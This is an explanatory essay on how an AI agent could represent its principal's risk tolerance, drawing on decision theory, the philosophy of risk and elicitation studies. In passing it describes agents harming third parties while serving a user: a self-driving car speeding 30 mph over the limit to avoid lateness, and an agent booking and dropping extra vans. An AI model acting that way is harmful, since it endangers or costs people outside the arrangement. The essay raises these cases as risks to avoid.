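# How to give an AI agent its principal's risk tolerance

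## What risk tolerance is and what the agent needs to know

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions for someone with little supervision. It may move savings between funds, book a flight or negotiate the price of a van. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Few of these actions have a certain result, so the agent often has to choose between a safe option and a riskier one that has a better result on average. People differ a good deal in which they would want. Risk tolerance is how much uncertainty about outcomes a person is willing to accept for a better expected result. Economists, psychologists and financial advisers studied it for decades before AI agents existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

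*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners, Nate and Kate, who are choosing between a fashionable new restaurant that takes no reservations and a mediocre one that does. Both value dinner at the new restaurant more than twice as much, and both put their chance of getting in at about 50%. Nate goes to the new restaurant anyway, while Kate books the mediocre one. An AI assistant that knew only their rankings and the odds would have no basis for treating them differently, so it would choose wrongly for one of them.

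So the assistant needs to know the person's goals (how much each outcome is worth to them), beliefs (how likely each outcome is) and, separately, attitude to risk. It can't tell these apart from behaviour alone. Clatterbuck and colleagues add a third diner, Tate, who doesn't mind risk but dislikes the food at the new restaurant. Tate books the mediocre place too. If the new restaurant started taking reservations, Kate would switch to it but Tate wouldn't, and an agent that had only copied their past bookings would miss this difference.

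### Putting a number on it

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. It doesn't measure how far apart the outcomes are. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin flip that pays 10 on heads and costs 1 on tails with one that pays 1,000,010 on heads and costs 1,000,001 on tails. Both have an expected value of 4.5, but hardly anyone would consider them equivalent.

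Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, averages what the outcomes are worth to the person instead of the dollars. A utility function is the formula that assigns this worth. If each further dollar adds less than the one before, a $10,000 loss takes away more utility than a $10,000 gain adds, and a gamble scores below its own expected value received for certain. The usual formula is

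u(w) = w^(1−gamma) / (1−gamma)

where w is the person's wealth and gamma is their relative risk aversion. At gamma = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the natural logarithm of w takes its place. At gamma = 0 utility is simply wealth, so the person is risk-neutral and goes by expected value. Higher numbers mean more caution.

Suppose Dana has $50,000 in savings and a gamma of 3. Someone offers her an even chance of gaining $20,000 or losing $10,000, and her agent has to decide whether to accept. Accepting would leave her with $70,000 or $40,000, an expected value of $55,000. At gamma 3, the utility of wealth w is −1/(2w²). These values are tiny, so we multiply them all by ten billion, which doesn't change their ranking. $70,000 then has a utility of −1.02 and $40,000 has a utility of −3.13, for an average of −2.07. Keeping the $50,000 has a utility of −2.00, which is higher, so the agent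 should refuse.

Running the formula backwards from the average utility gives the certainty equivalent, the sure amount a person values exactly as much as a given gamble. For Dana it is $49,115. Accepting would be as bad, by her lights, as handing over $885. The same offer looks different to people who share her savings but not her gamma:

| Gamma | Certainty equivalent of wealth after accepting | Choice against a sure $50,000 |
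|---|---|---|
| 0 | $55,000 | Accept |
| 1 | $52,915 | Accept |
| 2 | $50,909 | Accept |
| 3 | $49,115 | Refuse |

The answer changes from yes to no when gamma rises above about 2.5. At a gamma of 3, Dana would accept only if the possible gain rose to about $25,600, with the possible loss still at $10,000.

The parameter is called "relative" because the formula gives the same choice when a person's wealth and the stakes are multiplied by the same factor. With $500,000, Dana would turn down a chance to gain $200,000 or lose $100,000, but she would take the original offer. A gamma therefore means little until someone has decided what counts as wealth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) points out that, strictly, monetary outcomes in the theory describe a person's total fortune. The worked figures count only Dana's $50,000 as w. If she also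 had $200,000 of equity in a house and the agent counted it, then at the same gamma of 3 the original offer would be worth about $253,700 to her, against $250,000 for doing nothing, and the agent would accept.

### Other reasons to refuse the same offer

Dana's refusal follows from her gamma. Other people could refuse the same offer for reasons that no value of gamma describes, and they would then choose differently from her on the next offer.

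If the stakes were a hundred times smaller, with an even chance of gaining $200 or losing $100, the formula would make Dana nearly risk-neutral because the sums are so small next to her savings. The flip would be worth about $49 to her, close to its expected value of $50, and she would accept it. Real people often refuse such bets. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) asked 25 graduate students how large a gain would make an even chance of losing $100 acceptable, and the median answer was $202. For a possible loss of $25 it was $61, and for $150 it was $280. This is loss aversion, which means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. In their fitted model, it weighed about 2.25 times as much for the median student. The stakes were hypothetical and far below $10,000, but if the pattern holds at that level, a typical loss-averse person would hesitate over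 both versions of Dana's offer, while Dana refuses one and takes the other.

Using gamma to represent loss aversion produces absurd results. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if someone maximises expected utility and would reject an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth, they must also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. An agent that fitted a utility function to its principal's refusals of small bets could turn down nearly every bet with large stakes.

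Whether the agent should act on loss aversion at all is a separate question. In *New Vistas in Risk Profiling* (2017), a brief for investment professionals, Davies uses "risk tolerance" only for a stable, reasoned willingness to take risk over the long term. He classes loss aversion with short-term reactions, which an adviser should help the client manage and should keep out of the portfolio's design. That position depends on whether the principal's habitual judgement or a more considered one should govern.

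Risk capacity is how large a loss a person can bear financially or practically, regardless of their willingness to take risks. Davies separates it from risk tolerance with an imaginary investor, Christy, who invests $1 million for ten years. Her income covers all her spending and she will not need the money at the end, so the right level of risk depends only on her tolerance. Davies then supposes that she must spend the entire portfolio on a single purchase when the ten years are up. Her tolerance is unchanged, but the right level of risk falls faster and faster as the date approaches, reaching zero in the last days. If she could postpone the purchase or settle for something cheaper, she would regain some capacity.

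The same goes for smaller sums. Imagine someone with Dana's savings, a gamma of 1 and a $45,000 bill due next month. Under the formula, they should accept the offer, but there is a 50% chance it would leave them with $40,000 and unable to pay the bill. An agent that knew their gamma but not about the bill would accept and expose them to serious harm. Davies thinks capacity limits most investors more than tolerance does, and complains that the industry puts far more effort into measuring tolerance.

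Davies also complains that firms use the terms risk tolerance, capacity, appetite and attitude to mean different things, and that a single firm may even change its meaning from one client conversation to the next. The categories are also in dispute. Guidance from the CFA Institute, a professional body for the investment industry, builds an investor's profile from risk need, risk-taking ability and behavioural loss tolerance. Risk need is roughly the risk required to meet the client's goals. Davies would generally leave it out because, he argues, taking more risk to reach an expensive goal raises the chance of missing all the others. An agent that finds a "risk score" in a client's file can't assume it knows which of these the number measures.

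Dana's offer comes with known probabilities, but most real offers do not. Suppose a third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black and yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense only if black is less likely than red, and the second only if black is more likely. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that no probabilities could account for such choices, but that they were still deliberate and orderly. Both preferred bets have known odds, and economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

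One rule that philosophers and economists have proposed for such a person takes a weighted average of the expected utility at their best estimate of the odds and the expected utility at the worst odds they consider possible. Suppose someone with a gamma of 2 gets Dana's offer and guesses that the chance of gaining is one half, but cannot rule out 40%. The certainty equivalent is $50,909 at one half and $48,276 at 40%, so the choice depends on how much weight the person gives the worse odds. An agent that reduces every vague chance to a single estimate discards the uncertainty this person minds before it applies gamma.

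### Theories that put risk attitude elsewhere

Some theorists object to using the curve of the utility function to represent a person's attitude to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of two coffee drinkers. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first, but would want a very large upside before giving up a guaranteed minimum. Offered one cup for certain or a coin flip between none and two, both take the one cup. A curved utility function reproduces both choices, but it wrongly implies that the second drinker would enjoy the second cup less than the first.

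Risk-weighted expected utility, developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, treats the two separately. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best and starts with the value of the worst, since the person is sure to get at least that much. It then adds each improvement over the previous outcome, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. If the function squares the chance, a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%. For a coin flip that wins 200 or loses 100, Clatterbuck and colleagues calculate a value of −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, whereas the ordinary average is +50. Dana's offer is the same flip with each sum a hundred times larger. Someone who valued every dollar equally but squared the chances would score it at −$2,500 and refuse it, as Dana does. That person would also refuse the $200 version, which Dana accepts.

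Prospect theory, the model behind Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, departs further from the standard model. According to the theory, people value gains and losses from a reference point instead of total wealth, feel losses more sharply than equal gains, and overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

The best-known evidence for looking beyond the standard theory is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953:

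- $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise.

Most people take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. No utility function is consistent with both. The options in the first choice share an 89% chance of $1 million, and those in the second share an 89% chance of nothing. What the options share doesn't affect which has the higher expected utility. Without it, both choices are between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, so anyone who takes the safer option in one should take it in the other.

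Squaring the chances removes the conflict. Suppose $5 million is worth twice as much to someone as $1 million. The sure million then scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.99² + 0.10², or 0.9901, so the person takes the sure million. In the second choice, the chance at $1 million scores 0.0121 and the chance at $5 million scores 0.02, so the person takes the chance at $5 million.

The Allais paradox is less of a problem for giving an agent a gamma than its fame suggests. Tversky and Kahneman did find the pattern in 53% of 156 money managers, in a version with payoffs tied to the next day's move in the Dow Jones index. But Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, pooled 81 experiments and judged the effect fragile. It is most likely to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, and some experimental designs tend to reverse it.

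In *Ever since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested all the assumptions behind expected utility on each subject separately. For the vast majority, violations of the assumption that Allais attacked were small compared with violations of the more basic assumptions that a person can rank options consistently and prefers a gamble that is plainly better. The rival theories mostly keep those basic assumptions, so switching to one of them would not fix the larger problem. The standard formula is a reasonable first approximation for Dana's agent, as long as nobody treats it as a full explanation of why people turn down risks.

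### From the principal to the agent

A principal can give an agent a risk tolerance in four main formats. A personality label describes a character for the agent to take on, such as "cautious" or "a moderately risk-tolerant person". A mandate is a plain-language instruction that states purposes, priorities and what to avoid. A numeric limit sets a fixed bound on what the agent may do, such as a budget, a maximum loss or a sum above which it must ask for approval. A utility function is a formula, with a value for gamma, that the agent uses to rank the options. A format is faithful when the agent using it makes the choices that the informed principal would endorse.

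An agent can fail to match Dana's risk tolerance for three reasons. One is measurement error. Questionnaires and test gambles are unreliable, and scoring her at 2 instead of 3 would be enough to make the agent accept what she would refuse.

Writing the risk tolerance down can also introduce error. Someone may measure Dana's tolerance perfectly and then record it as "moderately cautious", which fits a person at 2 about as well as a person at 3. A limit of "never risk more than $10,000" would be exact but would still allow the agent to accept the offer, since $10,000 is the most she could lose.

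The last is how the agent interprets what it receives. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a user who asks for a restaurant reservation and adds "be risk averse!", and they warn that language models tend to overgeneralise from such instructions. If Dana told her agent to be careful, it might well decline the $200 flip that she would gladly take. An agent can misread a formula too. If it adds $200,000 of Dana's future salary to w, it will accept the original offer even though it applies a gamma of exactly 3.

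## Deciding whose attitude to risk should govern

All the figures so far assume that Dana's agent should follow Dana's gamma. Someone has to decide whether it should before anyone measures her gamma. The company that provides her agent may supply the same software to a hundred thousand other people. It could give every copy the same fixed attitude to risk, let each user set their own, or do something in between.

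### Proxy or tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models for AI agents. A proxy agent represents its user, much as an executor represents an estate, and copies the user's attitude to risk as closely as it can. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to get good results, and its developers either set its attitude to risk or tightly limit the user's choices. Their example is the fund menu in an American workplace pension. Experts assemble a conservative, a moderate and an aggressive portfolio, none of them all stocks or all bonds, and the saver picks one.

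The case for the proxy is strongest when other people take the agent's choices for the user's own. If an assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in Dana's name takes chances she never would, it misrepresents her, and she may fairly deny responsibility for what it did. Trust is another reason to use a proxy. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that an agent is trustworthy only for certain tasks and a certain user, because competence depends partly on that user's attitude to risk. Making bolder choices for Dana's own good is also paternalistic if she never agreed to them.

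How strong these reasons are depends on what a risk attitude is. Suppose an adviser stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a wild bet and wins. If her caution was only a strategy for ending up with enough money, she has lost nothing. But if she also cares, for its own sake, about not having her savings gambled, she has lost something even though the bet paid off. In her survey *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that this distinction is central. If people value safety in itself, the usual reasons for deferring to their values also apply to their risk attitudes. If caution is only a strategy, the case for deference is much weaker, and some cautious people might even like a bolder person to act for them. An agent could ask Dana whether she is one of them.

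One argument for a tool with fixed settings, over a proxy tuned to one person, is that some users' habits work against their aims. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce figures from the broker Charles Schwab for $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014. A conservative model portfolio would have grown to about $390,000 and an aggressive one to about $892,000, though the aggressive one fell 44% at its worst and the conservative one 14%. A user who rewards an agent for each safe choice could train it to invest conservatively while hoping for the larger sum. A tool is also easier to test. Its developer can publish how many flights its users miss and how long they wait in airports, whereas a proxy has no such record.

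Some attitudes to risk are also too reckless for an agent to copy. It would be hard to defend selling an assistant that puts all its client's money into lottery tickets, even if it matched the client's attitude perfectly. Within their legal duties, human advisers can refuse to help a client put everything into cryptocurrency, though they can't stop the client from doing it. Companies may also have to pay for what their software does. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a refund that its chatbot had wrongly promised a customer.

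Deference with guardrails, as Clatterbuck and colleagues call it, falls between the two models. The agent copies the user's attitude to risk unless that attitude is unreasonable. This would suit Dana, since a gamma of 3 is not extreme. But there is also an argument for overriding users whose attitudes are reasonable.

### The moral proxy problem

An artificial agent can't yet bear moral responsibility, so it must be acting on some human's behalf. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) calls the question of which human it represents the "moral proxy problem." It could be the user, who faces one choice at a time, or a developer or regulator, who decides how thousands of copies will choose. Thoma argues that when choices involve risk, these two perspectives require different settings.

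Her main example is a rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Going to the second would save more lives in expectation, 1.5 against 1, but many people would choose the first, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. A risk-neutral agent would have to choose the second even if the chance of saving three fell to 34%.

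Suppose a developer has to settle a hundred such choices at once, all the same way, with independent outcomes. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. Insisting on the safe option now seems unreasonable, and more repetitions strengthen the case against it. The same reasoning applies to money, so a developer with enough copies of an agent in use should make each one close to risk-neutral. The standard way of building agents, maximising the expected score on some objective, already does this and therefore favours the developer's perspective without anyone having argued for it.

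A cautious user has no obvious reason to accept a risk-neutral agent. If self-driving cars could prevent traffic jams by all driving in a similar style, each passenger could see the benefit of a common setting. In the rescue case, though, other people's choices don't change the odds of this rescue. According to Thoma, both options have drawbacks. If developers follow their users' attitudes to risk, they knowingly release agents that will almost certainly do worse overall. Imposing neutrality leaves users to live with choices they would not have made, and gives developers control of decisions that people used to make for themselves. In a shorter essay, Thoma suggests that the right answer may depend on the context.

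### Small bets, repeated

The conflict is easiest to resolve in cases like the coin flip that gains $200 or loses $100. Dana would take it, but a typical loss-averse person might not. A hundred independent flips would gain $5,000 on average, with about a 0.04% chance of losing money overall, and even the worst case would lose only $10,000. A developer looking at the whole series would therefore set the agent to accept every flip, even though a user judging each flip separately might set it to refuse them all.

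But the user faces the whole series as well. Thoma concedes in a footnote that people who meet the same kind of risk very often may have their own reason to be risk-neutral about each instance. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that automation makes such series more common, because an agent can make many more small decisions than a person would bother with. For frequent small choices, the agent can show its user the likely result of a year's decisions and ask about that, which may remove most of the disagreement with the developer.

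Repeating a large bet doesn't remove the reason to refuse it. Dana refuses the original $20,000 offer, and accepting it twice would be worse for her than accepting it once, because the certainty equivalent of her wealth would drop from $49,115 to $47,270. If she had to commit to five offers in advance, she would have a 1 in 32 chance of losing all her savings, and at a gamma of 3 no possible gain makes up for that. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, proves a general version of this result for people who, like Dana, mind a bet of fixed size less as they get richer. The wealth they need before accepting a bundle of favourable bets rises with the number of bets, so anyone too poor to accept one should also refuse a hundred.

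Philosophers disagree about whether risk attitudes still matter over a long series of choices under theories that, like Buchak's risk-weighted utility, put risk attitude outside the utility function. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that people who follow such theories and plan over the whole series would choose nearly as expected utility theory recommends. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that this argument fails and that the theories' recommendations remain distinct. Given this disagreement, an agent's designer can't assume that repetition will make a principal's caution irrelevant.

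### Whether one user's gain offsets another's loss

Suppose a hundred people with Dana's savings and gamma each get the $20,000 offer, with independent outcomes. A developer who adds up their results expects a total gain of $500,000, with the same 0.04% chance of an overall loss. But about fifty of them will each lose $10,000, and the winners don't have to compensate them.

If the users agreed beforehand to share the results equally, each of them should accept. Two people are enough.

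| Arrangement | Certainty equivalent of each person's wealth |
|---|---|
| Refuse | $50,000 |
| One person takes one offer | $49,115 |
| One person takes two offers | $47,270 |
| Two people take one each and split the result | $51,809 |
| A hundred people take one each and split the result | $54,938 |

Taking the same gamble repeatedly increases one person's total risk, whereas sharing it among several people divides the risk. The developer's argument for risk neutrality therefore applies to users' money only if someone actually shares the gains and losses among them. A public rescue service is responsible for the total number of lives it saves, so it has reason to add them up, but a company that runs savings agents has no comparable claim on its customers' gains.

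Similarly, Buchak (2017) holds in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* that a person may accept a worse result in one possible future for a better one in another, but that nobody else may use their own appetite for risk to justify shifting benefits between people in this way.

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, shows that the order of the calculation matters. If the developer values each person's prospects first and then adds the values, accepting the hundred offers is worth $4,911,500 and refusing them is worth $5,000,000. Adding the money first reverses the ranking. Mogensen thinks respect for people's risk attitudes requires valuing each person's prospects first, but he also shows a drawback. In his example, two people have the typical Allais preferences, and two schemes pay the same total on every lottery ticket but divide it differently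 between them. Both people prefer the same scheme, but someone who cares only about how good the outcome is overall must rank the schemes equally.

Even a real pool can fail to protect its members. Thoma's figures apply only to independent bets, and copies of one agent with the same data will often buy the same things. If a hundred agents put their users' savings into one fund, they have made a single large bet, and splitting the result protects no one.

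### When other people could be hurt

Dana's utility function contains only her own wealth. If her agent reserves three vans to be sure of getting one and drops two at the last minute, the calculation leaves out the sellers' losses. Raising her gamma could make this worse, because a more cautious agent might reserve a fourth van.

Clatterbuck and colleagues give a more dangerous case. The passenger of a self-driving car is very averse to being late, and the car calculates that driving 30 mph over the speed limit gives the best chance of arriving on time. Caution about being late therefore leads to reckless driving. A user's attitude to risk can justify what the agent does with the user's own money and time, but it doesn't justify endangering anyone else.

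Some harms come from the combined effect of many agents. If a large number of unusually bold agents entered a market, they could drive up prices and force cautious people to take more risk to take part. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to driving in Chicago, where traffic sometimes moves at 20 mph over the limit and careful drivers have to speed to keep up. No user can prevent this by changing one agent's settings, so here developers and regulators do have a reason to limit how much risk everyone's agents take.

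### When nobody knows the principal's attitude

A new agent may have to act before anyone has asked its principal about risk. Buchak imagines an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle a little. Buchak thinks people may choose either for themselves, but that you should give the acquaintance ice. Her Risk Principle, which she derives from such cases, is that you should follow the person's own attitude if you know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable.

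Buchak justifies the principle on the grounds that every disappointing result needs an explanation, and a bad result needs a stronger one. "It might have been a spasm" is a poor explanation to give someone in intense pain. But a missed benefit needs explaining too, so the principle doesn't require agents to consider only the worst case. If a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, heat would be the right choice. Buchak also denies that most people's willingness to take a risk is a reason to impose it on someone who might be in the minority, even though most people's liking for chocolate ice cream is a reason to buy chocolate for a stranger.

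Mogensen reports that she considers it only just reasonable to care roughly five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half. An even chance of an improvement then gets a weight of one sixth. If every dollar is worth the same, Dana's usual offer scores −$10,000 + $30,000/6, or −$5,000. An agent with this default would not risk $10,000 on a coin flip unless it could gain at least $50,000, whereas Dana would accept a possible gain of about $25,600.

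Under this default, the agent would refuse an even chance of gaining $40,000 or losing $10,000, a gamble Dana values at $1,693. It would also refuse the $200 flip each time it came up, and a hundred of those refusals would cost her the equivalent of $4,938. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle assumes the caution it is meant to justify, since it treats a loss as worse than a missed gain of the same size. A client whose planner is too timid has lost a chance at something she values and has grounds to complain.

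Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that choosing the riskier option for someone is easier to justify when they are vulnerable and have only bad options. For example, if someone has $40,000 and will lose their home unless they find $45,000 this week, keeping the $40,000 safe guarantees that they lose the home.

It is also unclear whether people follow Buchak's principle in practice. A meta-analysis cited in Thoma's survey found that people choosing for someone else are more cautious in some settings and bolder in others. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects Buchak's extension of the idea from one person to the design of a whole society, but an agent with a single principal doesn't need that extension.

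The default is easier to defend as a temporary setting. Under Buchak's own principle, it applies only until the agent knows the person's attitude, and the agent can easily ask. Even a rough answer, such as one of the five classes that Clatterbuck and colleagues propose, would rule out some of the worst mistakes.

### A working rule

These arguments support different settings for different decisions, even within one agent. Before a decision, or a class of similar decisions, whoever sets up the agent can go through four questions in this order:

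1. Could anyone outside the arrangement be hurt? If so, limit that risk first, whatever the principal's attitude. The remaining questions apply only to options within the limit.
2. Who bears the loss? If it falls on the principal alone, use the principal's attitude. Where the choices are small, frequent and independent, apply it to the whole series.
3. Do the people involved really share gains and losses, by prior agreement, and are the risks independent? If both hold, the agent can be close to neutral, as long as the possible loss is small next to the pool.
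4. Is the principal's attitude unknown? Then ask. Until there is an answer, lean towards caution and prefer choices that the principal can reverse, unless the safe option is itself a disaster.

For Dana's savings, the second question is decisive, and the agent should use her gamma of 3. The answer is mixed for a company whose agent books ten thousand trips a year. The fares come out of one budget, so the agent can be nearly neutral about ticket prices and change fees. It should be more cautious about missed connections, because each one leaves a particular employee in an airport overnight, and the company's savings on other people's tickets don't compensate that employee.

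## Measuring the principal's risk tolerance

The examples so far assume that Dana's gamma is known to be 3. A real agent would have to learn it, or learn a cruder measure that serves its purpose. Economists call learning a person's preferences from questions, test choices or observed behaviour "elicitation". The methods range from asking a single question to studying years of spending records. Each method's output limits which formats it can be used for.

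| Method | What it produces | Format it can feed |
|---|---|---|
| One general question, 0 to 10 | A position relative to other people | Personality label |
| The same question for money, travel, health and so on | A separate position for each domain | A label or mandate for each domain |
| A few lotteries in order of risk | A wide band of gamma | Label or rough utility function |
| Price list | A narrower band, for prizes of one size | Utility function for similar stakes |
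| Adaptive choice questions | A narrow band at stakes the principal really faces | Utility function or numeric limit |
| Past behaviour | Choices mixed with beliefs and circumstances | Numeric limit, or examples to imitate |

### One question, or one for each part of life

The simplest method is to ask people how willing they are to take risks. The largest test of this method used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. In *Individual risk attitudes*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009) analysed the 2004 wave, which covered 22,019 people. Interviewers asked whether they were generally fully prepared to take risks or tried to avoid them, on a scale from 0 ("not at all willing to take risks") to 10 ("very willing to take risks"). The most common answer was 5, the average was 4.4, and about 7% answered 0.

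The survey repeated the question for driving, money, sport and leisure, careers and health. People were most willing to take risks in their careers, with an average of 3.6, and least willing with money, at 2.4. Someone who was bold in one area tended to be bold in the others. The correlations between answers were typically about 0.5, where 0 means the answers are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step. A single underlying dimension accounted for about 60% of the variation, and the rest was either specific to one area or noise. How late Dana leaves for the airport would therefore give her agent only weak evidence about how to invest her savings.

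A savings agent should therefore ask about willingness to take financial risks. People who were one standard deviation more willing than average to take them were about 12 percentage points more likely to live in a household that owned shares. For the question about willingness to take risks in general, the difference was only 3 points. Dohmen and colleagues still found the general question the best overall predictor across share ownership, sport, self-employment and smoking. The more recent *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* measures attraction to risk separately from how often people take risks, and finds that the general score falls short as a predictor of how often they do.

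To test whether the answers predicted choices with money at stake, interviewers visited another 450 adults at home. After answering the questionnaire, each person made 20 choices between a sure sum and an even chance of €300 or nothing. The sure sum started at zero and rose by €10 a row, and one person in seven received real money for one of their choices. For each extra point on the 0-to-10 scale, people tended to switch to the sure sum when it was about €6 higher. The answers therefore help predict these choices, but the switching points of people who gave the same answer still differed by about €65.

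Survey answers also convert roughly to gamma. For someone with no wealth, an answer of 0 corresponds to a gamma of about 2.9, and each additional point lowers gamma by 0.38. More wealth raises gamma. Dana's gamma is 3, and her agent would start accepting the $20,000 offer at 2.5. At that rate, the difference is only 1.3 points on the survey scale.

### Choosing between lotteries

Lottery questions state the sums and the odds, so an agent can use the answers in calculations. The quickest kind lists a few options in order of risk and asks people to choose one. The German survey told people to imagine that they had won €100,000 and that a bank offered them an investment that was equally likely to double or halve in value. They could invest nothing, €20,000, €40,000 and so on, up to the full amount.

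If the sums were in dollars and Dana counted her $50,000 of savings along with the prize, she would invest $20,000. So would anyone with the same savings and a gamma between about 2.4 and 7.3. That range is wide, but its lower end is almost exactly where people switch from accepting to refusing her usual offer. A single coarse question can therefore settle a decision if the boundary between its answers is close to the point where the decision changes.

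The best-known method is the price list. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave 212 subjects a list of ten choices between two lotteries. The safer lottery paid either $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one paid either $3.85 or $0.10. Both lotteries had the same chance of paying their higher prize, and that chance rose by ten percentage points with each choice.

| Chance of the higher prize | Average payoff, safe | Average payoff, risky | Coefficient at which both are equally good |
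|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | −1.71 |
| 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | −0.95 |
| 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | −0.49 |
| 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.15 |
| 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | 0.15 |
| 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.41 |
| 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.68 |
| 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.97 |
| 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | 1.37 |
| 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | None: risky is always better |

A risk-neutral person chooses the lottery with the higher average payoff, which is the safe one in the first four rows and the risky one after that. Cautious people switch later, and people who enjoy risk, whose coefficients are negative, switch earlier. Someone who makes six safe choices prefers the safe lottery at 60%, which means their coefficient is above 0.41, and the risky one at 70%, which means it is below 0.68.

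With a coefficient of 0.5, utility is proportional to the square root of the prize. At 60%, the square roots average 1.354 for the safe lottery and 1.304 for the risky one. At 70%, they average 1.369 and 1.468, so the person switches to the risky lottery.

Holt and Laury put only the prize into the utility function, as if the person had no other wealth, so this coefficient doesn't mean the same thing as Dana's gamma. If Dana applied her gamma of 3 to her total savings, she would make four safe choices, the same number as a risk-neutral person.

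Suppose she made six safe choices, as nearly a quarter of the subjects did. An agent that stored 0.5 as her gamma and applied it to her savings would accept the $20,000 offer and value it as a gain of about $3,960. If the agent instead included her $50,000 when fitting gamma to the same six choices, it would need a value between about 15,000 and 26,000, which is the kind of absurd result Rabin's theorem predicts.

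The size of the prizes also affects how cautious people are, but mainly when the prizes are real. When Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes by 20, the average number of safe choices rose from 5.2 to 6.0. At 90 times the original prizes, where the safe lottery paid $180 or $144, the average among 18 subjects was 7.2. With imaginary prizes, the average stayed near 5 at every scale. Of 93 people who faced both real and imaginary versions of the 20-fold prizes, 44 were more cautious with real money and 7 were less cautious. Subjects usually faced the large real prizes after the small and imaginary ones, so the order might have contributed, but *Pay Few Subjects but Pay Them Well* lists several later experiments that confirm the effect of larger prizes. A setup quiz for an AI agent normally pays nothing, so it will probably make its user look bolder than they are.

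It isn't safe to extrapolate risk aversion from small stakes to much larger ones. Holt and Laury fitted a curve on which relative risk aversion rises from about 0.3 for a $2 prize to 1.2 for a $180 prize. The curve matches their data well, but at $20,000 it gives a relative risk aversion of about 30.

Price lists can also use outcomes other than money. For a travel agent, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest a choice between two journeys. One has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and otherwise takes 16, and the other has a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and otherwise takes 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so someone who chooses the first gives up a chance of a quick trip to avoid a very long one. By varying the times, the agent can learn how many extra hours of travel its principal would accept for more certainty. This measure is more useful for booking flights than a coefficient from dollar lotteries.

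### Questions that depend on the last answer

Any given person will find most rows of a price list easy, so their answers to those rows provide little information. An adaptive method chooses each question based on the previous answers. Clatterbuck and colleagues point to algorithms that pick the comparison that would most reduce uncertainty about the user's preferences. A simple version for Dana could vary only the possible gain, keeping the odds even and the possible loss at $10,000.

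| Possible gain | Dana's answer | What it implies about her gamma |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Refuse | Above 2.5 |
| $40,000 | Accept | Below 3.6 |
| $28,000 | Accept | Below 3.15 |
| $23,000 | Refuse | Above 2.8 |

Four answers about stakes like those her agent will face put her between 2.8 and 3.15. But the questions get closer and closer to the point where she is indifferent, where people find it hardest to choose. Holt and Laury noticed that subjects were more likely to cross out and change answers near the row where they switched from one option to the other.

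If Dana had a 10% chance of answering each question wrongly, she would have a 34% chance of making at least one mistake in four questions. An accidental "yes" to the first offer would restrict the search to values below 2.5, and a method that treats every answer as final could not correct the mistake. A better method treats answers as evidence that could be wrong and repeats, in different words, the questions that the result depends on.

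### Reading past behaviour

An agent with access to a trading account or a travel history could infer risk tolerance from those records instead of asking questions. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider real behaviour a more valid guide than hypothetical choices, because the decisions are of the same kind as those the agent will make and the person has lived with the results. The records also don't depend on memory or self-description. People asked about their past risks tend to recall the surprising or unpleasant episodes and may describe themselves flatteringly.

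But, as with the three diners, behaviour alone doesn't separate a person's attitude to risk from their goals and beliefs. Suppose someone with $50,000 turned down Dana's usual offer. Their gamma must be above 2.5 if they thought the chance of gaining was 50%, but it only has to be above about 1 if they thought the chance was 40%.

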